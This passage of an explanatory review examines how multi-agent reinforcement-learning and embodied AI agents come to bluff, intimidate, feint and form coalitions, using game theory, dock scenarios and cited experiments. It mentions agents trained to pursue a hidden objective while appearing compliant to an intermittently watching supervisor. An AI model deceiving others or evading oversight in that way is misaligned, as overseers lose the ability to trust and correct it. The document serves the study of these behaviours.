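# Bluffing, intimidation and coalitions learned by groups of embodied AI agents

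## What counts as bluffing, intimidation or a coalition, and what counts as unprogrammed?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body in a physical or simulated space, such as a warehouse robot or a figure in a simulator. Engineers train many such agents by trial and error, often several at once in a shared space where the agents compete for room, objects or time. Agents trained this way sometimes learn tactics that nobody programmed, such as blocking a rival, drawing it to the wrong side, threatening it with a collision or joining forces against it, because these tactics earn more reward.

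How far researchers have shown that groups of embodied AI agents learn unprogrammed bluffing, intimidation and coalitions depends largely on how those terms are defined. "Deception" can cover anything from a grasshopper's moss-coloured camouflage to a calculated lie, and "unprogrammed" can cover behaviour that the designers rewarded.

### Two robots and one dock

Picture two delivery robots, A and B, in a warehouse with a single charging dock. Both batteries are low. Each robot is an agent: it takes in observations (camera images, its battery level, the position of the other robot) and issues motor commands. The rule that turns observations into commands is its policy. In reinforcement learning nobody writes the policy by hand. The designers write a reward, which is a number for each outcome, say a small gain for every minute of charging and a loss for a collision, and a learning algorithm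 adjusts the policy so that it collects more. In the standard notation, which Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, set out, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action the policy picks in that state, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Robot A wants the dock" is shorthand for "this sum goes up when A charges."

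Robot B does not appear in A's sum and affects it only because B's movements change which states A ends up in. When both robots learn at once, each to increase its own reward or a shared one, the setting is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and each has to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. A common method is self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) points out that the opponent gets stronger whenever the agent does, so the scores alone may not show that either has improved.

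The dock is also a mixed-motive game, meaning that the robots' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They conflict over who charges first, but a crash would be bad for all of them.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, distinguish two ways for one learner to shape another in such games: changing the other's rewards or changing what the other observes. Their agents are language models that exchange text and have no bodies, but the distinction also applies to the dock. A threat lowers the reward B can expect from the dock, while a trick leaves that reward unchanged and misleads B through what it observes.

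### Threats, bluffs, feints and coalitions

Intimidation is making another agent yield by the prospect of harm. Suppose A drives toward the dock at full speed on a line that crosses B's path, and B brakes because it expects a crash. A has intimidated B. If A's policy would have held its course, the threat was honest, because B was right to expect a crash.

Now suppose that A's policy brakes at the last moment whenever a rival stands firm. The same charge is then a bluff, a display of strength or intent that the agent does not have or would not carry out. A recording of B giving way looks identical in both cases, because they differ only in what A would have done if B had kept coming. To tell them apart, researchers have to make B keep coming and see whether A brakes.

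A bluff need not involve a threat. Suppose A's charging connector is broken, but A parks in front of the dock with its charging arm out, as though about to plug in. B leaves to look for power elsewhere. A has displayed an intent it cannot carry out, without threatening B with harm.

A feint is a movement that suggests one action in order to gain from the opponent's reaction to it. For example, A swings left as if to go round a shelf, B moves over to block that side, and A cuts right and docks. B loses the dock without facing any danger, so this is deception without a threat. The nearest idea in the study of animals is tactical deception, a term Whiten and Byrne (1988) used in *Tactical deception in primates* for an "honest" act from an animal's normal repertoire, performed in a different context to mislead familiar individuals. A's swing fits this description rather well, because A makes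 the same movement when it really is going left, and the swing fools B only because A usually does go left after it.

A coalition is a set of agents with separate rewards that act together against others or to exclude them, so it needs a third robot. Robots A and B, with separate rewards, form a coalition if they take turns charging at the dock and whichever is not charging parks across the aisle to keep C out. If the designers give A and B a single joint reward, the two are a team, and shutting out C is ordinary teamwork in the designers' own terms. If A and B let C have a turn too, they are merely queuing. A coalition can be open about what it is doing, and it can also use threats and feints.

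### Two definitions of deception

Philosophers have not agreed on how to define deception or lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted, and the dictionary definition (a false statement made with the intention to deceive) has numerous problems. Under that definition, a robot without language cannot lie because it makes no statements, though it can still mislead by how it moves.

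The broader of the two definitions of deception used for machines comes from Bond and Robinson (1988), who wrote about the evolution of deception and described it as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Wagner and Arkin (2009), roboticists who wanted a robot to hide from pursuers, adopted this definition because it covers both conscious and unconscious, intentional and unintentional deception. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011), a longer paper, breaks deception into five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the target receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the target does. In the paper's example, a grasshopper looks like rock and moss. The insect's biology does the "selecting", and a predator sees no grasshopper and moves on. No step requires the deceiver to have a mind. Functional deception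 applies this idea to learning agents. It is behaviour that benefits an agent by making another respond as if something false were true, whatever the agent represents internally.

Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli proposed a narrower definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*: agent S deceives agent T about a proposition when S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not itself believe the proposition. The definition reduces belief and intention to behaviour, so neither has to be found inside the machine. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. An agent intends an outcome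 if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over some alternative. One can test for intention by guaranteeing the outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent would then accept the alternative.

Sahbane and colleagues work this through in a small game of war in which one player bluffs. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees that choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so the target attacks and the signaller earns 1. If it defends instead, the target doesn't attack and the signaller earns 2. The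 signaller's best policy is therefore always to defend. Since the target then sees a defence every time, it does best not to attack, which is the right choice nine times in ten.

In the remaining case, the weak signaller meets all three conditions for deceiving the target. The target acts as it would towards a strong opponent and would have attacked had it seen that the signaller was weak, so it holds a false belief. The signaller does not share that belief. If the target could never attack, the weak signaller would retreat and collect 3, so it defended in order to prevent an attack.

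The two definitions differ on cases where misleading another robot brings a benefit but is not intended. Suppose a worn wheel makes robot A lurch left whenever it accelerates, B mistakes the lurch for a turn, and A therefore gets the dock more often. This is deception under Bond and Robinson's definition but not under that of Ward and co-authors, because A's policy would be the same if B ignored the lurch. If, after further training, the policy could correct the lurch but has learned to keep it against rivals that react and to steer straight against rivals that do not, A also meets the test for intention. *Evolution and Function of Deception*, a sociobiological account, distinguishes four levels in animals: misleading body form, fixed action patterns, learned behaviour and tactical deliberation. The lurch caused only by the worn wheel corresponds to body form, and the lurch that the policy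 has learned to keep corresponds to learned behaviour. Neither requires deliberation.

The functional definition is easy to apply to a recording, but it counts many lucky outcomes as deception, even if the words "tends to benefit" rule out a single accident. The intentional definition excludes luck, but applying it requires knowing what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. For a simulated agent, researchers can find this out by rerunning the episode in those situations. Sahbane and colleagues check every possible setting of their games, but they warn that this might become intractable in larger and more realistic ones. It seems sensible to treat functional deception as the default claim about a learned behaviour, and to claim intention only where someone has done the reruns.

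### Four senses of "unprogrammed"

Some robot deception is explicitly programmed. In Wagner and Arkin's experiments, a robot hides in one of three corridors. Before hiding, it uses an algorithm to work out what belief would lead the seeker to search the wrong corridor, then picks from a list the false trail (tracks, heat, sound) that should best produce that belief. The designers supplied both the list and the reasoning. Wagner and Arkin wrote that the question of how a robot might learn to act deceitfully "remains open".

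Once learning enters, four different things can go under the name "unprogrammed".

The designers may reward deception itself. They leave the trick to the training, but they pay for misleading. Call this rewarded deception.

Designers may reward agents only for winning a game in which deception helps. Agent A, for example, is rewarded for charging and learns that feints help it reach the charging dock. The feinting is emergent in the strict sense, meaning that training produced it without a reward term, an instruction or a demonstration for it.

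The behaviour may also come from human data. If A learned to drive from recordings of forklift drivers who creep forward until others stop, its creeping is copied from them, even though its designers never asked for it. Copying is much harder to rule out in a robot that runs on a language model, because human writing is full of bluffs and threats.

Finally, the behaviour may go against the designers' instructions. They told A not to mislead other robots, and it does.

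That last sense concerns what the designers forbade, so it overlaps with the others, since a forbidden feint might be emergent or copied. It is the most directly relevant to whether people can control such systems. Emergent cases are the relevant ones for judging whether learning by itself produces bluffs and threats. Even in those cases the designers have some influence, because they chose the game.

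### What happens when designers pay for deception

Aitchison and colleagues provide the clearest example of rewarded deception, and their control group is at least as informative as the agents rewarded for deceiving. In the main scenario of their game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of a tiled map, one red soldier must find and shoot him, and one green soldier harvests trees and has no stake in the general. Soldiers see only five or six tiles around them, and only the red soldier can tell who is on which team. Moving the general takes two blue soldiers, so they have to work out whom to trust.

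The red agent earns a bonus for actions that lower other players' belief in its true role. Its software estimates, for each observer, the ratio

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) · P(z)

where π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier of role z would take action a in what the observer takes to be the situation, and P(z) is the observer's current belief that this soldier has role z. The bonus is −log ρ. To put invented numbers on it: a blue soldier thinks a stranger is red with probability 0.2, green with 0.2 and blue with 0.6. The stranger, who is red, does something that reds do 10% of the time, greens 60% and blues 50%. Then ρ is 0.10/0.44, or about 0.23. The observer's belief in "red" should drop from 20% to under 5%, and the bonus comes to about 1.5. An observer who already knows the truth yields no bonus, because nothing red does will shift its belief. Aitchison and colleagues named the method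 Bayesian belief manipulation, and set its weight so that it supplied roughly a quarter of red's reward.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four runs with the bonus and four without. Blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles when facing red agents that earned the bonus, compared with 0.707 when facing ordinary ones. A blue soldier that ignored its observations and went by head counts would have managed 0.659, so they conclude that the deceivers left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing. The margins of error (0.08 and 0.07) are too wide for that comparison to be reliable. With the bonus, red's average score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, so red still lost most of the time.

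Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though Aitchison and colleagues had set out to design a game in which good strategies would require sustained deception. They suggest that deception was worth less to red than they had expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy is hard to learn.

Green, however, became steadily more deceptive with no incentive to do so. The software logged the bonus that each soldier would have earned, whether or not the soldier received it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to anything that looked green, so green had to stop looking green to survive. If they are right, green's deception was emergent, but it was a response to deception that the designers may have rewarded.

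Lewis and Miller study an agent that hides its destination from an observer, which watches it move and guesses which of several candidate goals it is heading for. They build on the ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues (2021), which discards actions that make too little progress towards the real goal and then picks the remaining action that leaves the observer most uncertain. The model measures uncertainty as entropy, which for two candidate goals ranges from 0 bits when the observer is sure to 1 bit when it considers both equally likely. The designers programmed the preference for ambiguity, though they put it in the rule that selects actions rather than in the reward.

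Lewis and Miller found that this method failed when the agent had to learn by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, because it had practised only the honest routes to each goal and knew little about the winding ones in between. They had the agent practise on the deceptive routes instead, then added a pirate who tries to reach the real goal first. On grid maps, the pirate caught the unimproved deceiver in 79.5% of trials, an honest agent in 64.5% and the improved deceiver in 54.0%.

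The ten-point gain was smaller than Lewis and Miller had expected. They explain that some deceptive moves made the pirate less confident without changing its course, so the detour was wasted, while others sent it towards a decoy that lay on the way to the real goal. The reward evidently comes from Wagner and Arkin's fifth step, that the target must act differently.

Lewis and Miller consider only hiding the truth, not showing something false. A pirate who thinks each destination is equally likely has no false belief, so under the definition of Ward and co-authors, the agent's ambiguity would not be deception until the pirate sets off for the wrong place.

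Real machines have learned this kind of designed deception. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a surface boat and a drone to pursue a private objective while appearing compliant to a supervisor who checks only occasionally.

### How physical the evidence is

A four-step scale helps separate such results. The lowest step is the abstract game, in which agents choose from a list and space plays no part. The war game and the text-only persuaders of Li and colleagues belong here. In a grid world, such as *Rescue the General*, agents occupy tiles and move one tile at a time. Distance, line of sight and blocking now matter, but the body is a coloured square that can stop or reverse instantly. A physics simulation adds mass, momentum, contact and sometimes balance, so a body can be too slow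 to carry out the trick its policy selects. Hardware adds noisy sensors, delays, wear, and damage that restarting the program can't undo. Some work falls between steps. Lewis and Miller also tested their agent on a continuous plane, where it picks a speed and a heading. It moves more smoothly there than on a grid but hardly has a body.

A result's place on this scale is independent of the sense in which the behaviour was unprogrammed, though the two are easy to confuse. Wagner and Arkin used real robots as well as simulation, but they programmed the deception by hand. A real robot that misleads another may therefore be weaker evidence of emergent deception than a coloured square in a simulation that does so without being programmed to.

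Moving from one level to the next can also change the tactic. On a grid, robot A's swing to the left takes one move. A loaded delivery robot making the same swing has to brake, turn and accelerate again, and B may have reached the dock by then.

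## Why would a learning agent bluff or threaten if nobody rewarded it for doing so?

A robot rewarded only for charging is also indirectly rewarded for anything that makes a rival give up the dock. Whether bluffing increases its reward depends on how much reward the dock provides, how much reward it would lose by fighting, and how often rivals refuse to back down. With two robots and one dock, we can work this out in a few lines of algebra.

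### The dock game in numbers

Suppose half of all robots are strong and the other half are weak because their motors have worn. Robot A knows whether it is strong or weak, but robot B cannot tell by looking at it. A can drive at the dock as if ready to fight for it (a display), or turn away and leave the dock to B. If A displays, B either gives way or challenges. A challenge leads to a shoving match, which A wins if it is strong and loses if it is weak. The dock is worth 2. The loser of the match takes damage worth 1, and the winner takes none.

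| | B gives way | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Strong A displays | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets −1 |
| Weak A displays | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A turns away | A gets 0, B gets 2 | (no fight) |

A strong robot should always display, since it ends up with the dock whatever B does. A weak robot's best choice depends on B. If weak robots never displayed, B would do best to give way to every display, and a weak robot that tried one would gain 2 at no risk. If weak robots always displayed, half of all displays would be bluffs and a challenge would earn B 0.5 on average, so B would challenge every time and weak robots would do better to turn away. Both patterns are therefore unstable. In a stable mixture, weak robots display only some of the time, B challenges only some displays, and neither robot can gain by changing its own policy alone. Game theorists call this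 a Nash equilibrium.

To find it, let q be the share of displays that are bluffs. A challenge earns B, on average,

2q − 1 · (1 − q) = 3q − 1

and giving way earns 0. B has no reason to prefer either when q = 1/3. Strong robots display every time and weak ones with some probability b, so bluffs make up b/(1 + b) of all displays. That comes to a third when b = 1/2. As for B, if it challenges a fraction c of displays, a bluff earns the weak robot 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c, which equals the 0 it gets from turning away when c = 2/3.

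So weak robots bluff half the time, a third of displays are bluffs, and rivals challenge two displays in three, although no robot is rewarded for bluffing itself. Weak robots gain nothing from bluffing on average, but it leaves B worse off. B would average 1 per encounter if weak robots always turned away and it trusted every display. In equilibrium it averages 0.5, and the other 0.5 is lost to damage because half of all encounters end in a fight.

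If the penalty for losing a fight rises to 4, B's expected gain from a challenge is 2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4, which is positive only if more than two thirds of displays are bluffs. Only half the robots are weak, so even if all of them bluff, B does better to give way. Every weak robot therefore bluffs, no rival challenges, and B learns nothing from the display because every robot makes it. The weak signaller in the war game of Sahbane and colleagues was in the same position.

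More generally, if the dock is worth V and the penalty for losing a fight is C, weak robots bluff with probability C/V when C is below V, and always bluff when C is above V. Larger penalties protect bluffers because a rival that cannot tell bluffs from honest displays loses more when it challenges an honest one.

### Threats without any deception

Hidden weakness makes bluffs possible, but intimidation can arise even between equally strong robots. The standard model is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of John Maynard Smith and George Price's work on animal contests, beginning with *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). A hawk fights for a prize worth V until it wins or is hurt, while a dove gives way to a hawk and splits the prize evenly with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2.

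If a share p of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: p · (V − C)/2 + (1 − p) · V

dove: (1 − p) · V/2

Setting them equal gives p = V/C, provided C is larger than V. If the dock is worth 2 and losing a fight subtracts 4, half the population fights. Hawks then average ½ · (−1) + ½ · 2 = 0.5, and doves average ½ · 1 = 0.5. If hawks became more common, they would hurt each other more often and score lower than doves, so their share would fall back to half. In animals, the more successful behaviour spreads through breeding. A learning algorithm can have the same effect, either across a group of robots or within one policy that fights half the time.

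Doves yield here to an honest threat, but only because losing a fight carries a large penalty. If the penalty were 1, a hawk that met another hawk would still average 0.5, which is better than the 0 it would get by yielding, so every agent would fight and none would be intimidated.

### Free signals and costly ones

Robots couldn't reliably avoid the damage by announcing their strength over the radio, because weak robots would claim to be strong too. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when sending a message has no direct effect on either party's payoff, how much an informed party can convey depends on how far the two parties' interests diverge.

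Suppose a robot tells a charging scheduler how empty its battery is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every level equally likely. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the robot needs, but the robot wants 0.1 more. If the scheduler took exact figures at face value, the robot would inflate them. The robot can still report truthfully with two coarse messages, "low" for needs below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The scheduler answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A robot that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either answer. Robots that need less prefer to say "low" and robots that need more prefer to say "high", so none has a reason to lie. As the conflict grows, the messages have to become coarser, and once the robot wants over 0.25 more than it needs, the scheduler can learn nothing from them.

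Each robot at the dock wants to charge first however strong the other is, so even a weak robot would claim to be strong, and the other learns nothing from a radio message saying so. Radio messages are still useful when the robots want the same outcome, for example when they are settling which side to pass on. Similarly, when researchers evolved foraging robots in simulation, the robots' lights became much less informative once the robots competed for food.

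Unlike a radio message, driving at the dock exposes a weak robot to a fight. The zoologist Magnus Enquist showed in *Communication during Aggressive Interactions with Particular Reference to Variation in Choice of Behaviour* (1985) that this risk can keep a signal honest even when the signal itself takes no effort to make. In his model, both contestants signal, and they fight if their signals match.

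With the dock's numbers, a fight between equals is worth 0.5 to each robot, as it is between hawks when losing is worth −1. An honest weak robot fights other weak ones and gives way to strong ones, so it averages 0.25. A weak robot that signals strength scares off the other weak ones and collects 2, but the strong ones attack it before it can get away. If such a beating is worth −D, the bluffer averages (2 − D)/2, so the honest robot does better once D exceeds 1.5.

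So heavy damage from losing suppresses bluffing in Enquist's model but made it universal in the dock game, because the rivals differ. In the dock game, B is certain to lose to a strong robot, so the risk of heavy damage deters B from challenging a robot that might be bluffing. In Enquist's model, half the rivals are strong themselves, strong enough to challenge anyone. Whether heavier damage would make a real fleet of robots more honest probably depends on whether the fleet contains such challengers.

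Another way to keep a signal informative is to make it hard to produce. This is the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in *Mate Selection—A Selection for a Handicap* (1975). Suppose A has to drag a heavy pallet past B before claiming the dock, and that this reduces a strong robot's reward by 0.5 and a weak one's by 2.5. Claiming the dock adds only 2, so a weak robot would lose more than it gained, and B can safely give way to any robot that drags the pallet.

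Dragging the pallet makes displays more honest, however, only if it lowers a weak robot's payoff more than a strong one's. If it lowers every robot's payoff by 1, a bluff earns 1 − 3c, and B needs to challenge only one display in three to make bluffing unprofitable. But B's own payoffs haven't changed, so a third of displays are still bluffs.

### How training reinforces a bluff

An equilibrium shows which policies would be stable, but not how a robot that knows no game theory would arrive at one. Many robots learn by policy-gradient methods, which try actions partly at random and make each one more or less likely according to the reward that followed. In its simplest form the update after each encounter is

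θ ← θ + α · R · ∂ log π(a)/∂θ

where θ is an adjustable number in the policy (a neural network has millions of them), α is the step size, R is the reward collected, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. To make this concrete, let a weak robot's policy consist of a single θ, with display probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Early in training, the weak robot, A, displays 5% of the time because its policy is still partly random. In one encounter it drives at the dock by chance. B has mostly met strong robots that do this, so it gives way, and A collects a reward of 2. The derivative in the formula equals 1 − p, or 0.95, so with a step size of 0.5 the update adds 0.95 to θ. This raises the display probability from 5% to 12%. If B had challenged, the reward would have been −1 and the probability would have dropped to about 3%. When A turns away, it collects 0, and in this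 simple version θ does not change.

Averaged over many encounters, the update pushes θ in proportion to

p(1 − p) · (2 − 3c)

This is positive as long as B challenges fewer than two-thirds of displays, the same threshold as in the equilibrium. The factor p(1 − p) makes learning slow at first, when the robot rarely tries the display, and faster as displays become more common.

B's reaction affects the update only through R, and B's beliefs don't appear in it, so the policy can learn to exploit a false belief without representing beliefs at all. The robot also doesn't have to know that it is weak. If the policy has no input for its own strength, it learns the same display rate for strong and weak robots. Displaying then averages 2 − 1.5c, which is positive however often B challenges, so weak robots learn to display too. Their displays still show a strength they lack, though it would be hard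 to call that intentional.

### Agents that plan through a rival's inferences

An agent can also learn to bluff by predicting what its rival will conclude from each action. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other, and takes one. Walking farther lowers its reward. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but doesn't know how much the buyer values each fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second purchase. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

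The agents differ in their depth of theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what another agent believes and wants. The simplest buyer picks whichever fruit is better value for the walk. The simplest seller uses that choice to infer how much the buyer values the fruit. If the buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the seller concludes that it values apples at 8 or more and charges just under 8.

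A more sophisticated buyer simulates this seller before moving. Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is nine steps away while the apple is one. These numbers are invented and leave out the randomness that the model adds to choices. Fetching the orange earns the buyer 0.5 but reveals its taste, so the seller charges nearly 9 for the next orange and the buyer makes about 1 in total. Taking the apple instead loses 0.5, but most buyers would take a fruit that close, so the seller learns little and prices the orange at around 5. The buyer then buys the orange and ends up with about 4.

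The seller at the next level of reasoning models that buyer and becomes sceptical. When the apple is right by the entrance, taking it requires almost no effort, and the seller ignores the signal. As the apple gets farther away, bluffing takes more effort, and the seller gives the buyer's choice more weight when setting the price. A buyer that models this sceptical seller can gain little from further deception. The handicap principle reappears here, although nobody programmed it in.

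Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind leads to deception only when the two agents' rewards also conflict. Nobody rewarded these buyers for misleading anyone, but the designers gave them an accurate model of the seller. The experiment shows that a planner with such a model and a conflicting reward will deceive, but not whether training would produce the model. The game is also abstract, and distance in it only reduces the buyer's reward.

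Aitchison and colleagues' method falls between the two routes. Their red soldier learned by trial and error, but the software that calculated its bonus had to estimate what red thought blue believed. The same action can look suspicious if blue knows that red has seen the general, but innocent if blue doesn't know. They stopped at this second level of reasoning, citing earlier findings that going deeper brings little extra benefit.

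A robot that learns to bluff by trial and error needs many encounters, and its bluff fits the rivals it trained with. A robot that plans can bluff at a first meeting if it can predict what the rival will infer, but planning takes a lot of computation. By Alon and colleagues' formula, reasoning three levels deep with ten candidate models of a rival means solving a thousand planning problems.

Defending against planners can require deeper reasoning, but reasoning too deeply can lead an agent to see deception where there is none. In the simulations of *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), agents that investigate deception had to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes overcautious agents that lost reward because they mistook an honest partner's behaviour for trickery. A robot that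 challenged every display at the dock would make a similar mistake if most of the displays were honest.

### Poker and Stratego

Programs without bodies learned to bluff long ago. The smallest example is Kuhn poker, which has three cards (jack, queen and king). Each player stakes 1, and only a single bet of 1 is allowed. If the first player passes, the second should always bet with the king and should bet a third of the time with the jack, which cannot win a showdown. If the first player holds the queen, one in four of the bets it faces is then a bluff. It must pay 1 for the chance to win 3, so calling and folding are equally good on average. This is the same calculation as at the dock, with different stakes. Since the equilibrium includes bluffs, a program that comes close to it must bluff.

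The program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker with a strategy computed largely by playing against itself, and it bluffed without human examples to copy. In the board game Stratego, where players hide the ranks of their pieces, DeepNash (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) learned through self-play to move weak pieces as if they were strong. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon games platform.

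Such results have since become much cheaper. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, report reaching a level far above the best humans for a few thousand dollars. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as the reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores don't measure how often an agent bluffs, but they show that an agent rewarded only for winning can outplay the best humans when players hide information from one another.

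The learning method need not be specific to card games, which matters for robots. For years, researchers assumed that ordinary policy-gradient training would fail in games with hidden information, and they designed special algorithms for these games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches over about 7,000 training runs in five games, including Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice that the opponent can only partly see. The special algorithms did not outperform the ordinary ones, which include PPO (proximal policy optimization), a method engineers also widely use to train simulated robots. The researchers caution that four of the five games resemble one another and that other versions of the special algorithms might do better.

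Poker and Stratego are also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A fight in the dock game destroys value, so the game is not zero-sum and the guarantees that hold for zero-sum games do not carry over to it. One such guarantee is that a player using an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if both sides take turns in each role.

### What stops agents from learning to bluff

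A robot cannot reinforce a bluff that it never tries. Bluffing in Kuhn poker takes one action, which a random policy soon tries, but a robot may need a long series of movements to bluff. If a display requires ten correct movements in a row, and a robot moving at random gets each one right half the time, it will complete the display about once in a thousand tries. If the display requires twenty movements, it will complete it about once in a million.

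Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this problem in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. They put Kuhn poker on a grid, where a player had to walk to a particular square to make each move. The time limit allowed no wasted steps, and a player that failed to arrive forfeited. As the distance grew from zero to ten and then twenty steps, ordinary self-play increasingly failed to find some of the squares. In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, it learned nothing meaningful at twenty steps.

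The remedy was to start many training games partway through, from positions in 1,000 games by a scripted player that walked competently but chose its moves at random. Agents trained this way got much closer to the equilibrium. They did not copy the scripted player's choices, but starting from its positions meant they no longer had to find every bluff from scratch. Neither player saw the other on the grid, so the walking itself could not mislead anyone.

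An agent can also stop exploring too soon during training. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a four-player card game, PPO agents became steadily less random as they trained. A moderate entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, gave the best results, while too large a bonus led to worse play. A robot at the dock that loses its randomness early could settle on always turning away before it discovers that rivals yield.

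After one agent learns to bluff, its rival keeps learning. Chelărescu notes in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), a review of multi-agent learning, that methods designed for a single learner can become highly unstable when other agents are learning too. In the dock game, once more than a third of displays are bluffs, B's updates favour challenging. Once B challenges more than two-thirds of displays, A's updates favour turning away. Displays become honest again, B challenges less often, and bluffing returns.

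Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient learners left to themselves generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of settling at the equilibrium. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of games for testing such learners, adds that self-play makes cycling worse because the agents learn from data they produce themselves. A researcher who inspects the robots at a single moment may therefore see them bluffing constantly or not at all. An entropy bonus can damp the cycles, and Rudolph and colleagues note that the settings that work in these games use a larger bonus than is usual for an agent that trains alone.

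A learning agent can bluff far more often than the equilibrium rate if its rivals do not adapt. Against a robot that challenges only half of all displays, a bluff earns 0.5 on average, so a weak robot should bluff every time. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker agent that similarly learned to exploit its opponents' mistakes. The agent takes previous hands into account and was trained against a varied pool of weak opponents. It also learned to exploit opponents unlike any in the pool, without losing ground to equilibrium players.

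Bluffing can also fail to appear because the simulator penalizes lost fights too lightly, as when robots bounce off one another unharmed. When the penalty for losing is 0.1, weak robots in the dock game bluff only one time in twenty, and rivals challenge 95% of displays. In the hawk-dove game, all players fight at that penalty. The absence of bluffs and threats in such a simulator is therefore weak evidence about machines that can break. Designers who want safer robots often add a penalty for collisions. In the dock game, raising the penalty for a lost fight from 1 to 4 ends the fighting, but only because every bluff then succeeds.

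## Do agents that can signal learn to mislead one another?

Signalling theory predicts that agents with opposed interests will learn nothing from each other's lights or radio messages, because sending them carries no risk. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots with coloured lights, programs that bargain over fruit, and teams that share a communication channel in a grid world. Most of the selfish agents stopped signalling or sent messages with no content, rather than learning to lie outright. The clearest false messages came from an agent whose listeners could not adapt to it.

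### Robots that forage with lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red and were visible from anywhere in the arena. To tell them apart, a robot had to drive onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the grey paper and lost one if it was on the black. Each group completed ten one-minute trials.

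Each robot had two tracks, a camera with an all-round view and a ring that could glow blue. A robot neither gained nor lost points by glowing, so the glow mattered only because other robots could see it. A robot that glowed at the food could attract others, but only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

The controller was about as simple as a neural network can be. Its ten inputs were a food sensor, a poison sensor, and the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Each of its three outputs was a weighted sum of the inputs, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1:

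output = tanh(Σ wᵢ · inputᵢ)

Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third switched on the blue light whenever it rose above zero. The whole policy consisted of 30 weights. Its only memory was the food and poison readings, which faded by 5% per step after the robot left the paper and so halved in about 0.7 seconds. The robot could not plan, recognise another robot or remember which one had misled it.

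Floreano and colleagues trained the robots by artificial evolution. They stored each weight as eight bits in a "genome" and started with 100 colonies of ten robots, all with random genomes. After each round of trials, the software selected a fifth of the robots as parents, occasionally recombined their genomes, and flipped each bit with a probability of 1% to produce the next generation. They ran this process for 500 generations. No part of the score depended on signalling, so any signals that evolved were emergent in the strict sense.

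Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the software chose as parents either the best individuals or every robot in the best colonies. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and repeated them with the blue lights disabled.

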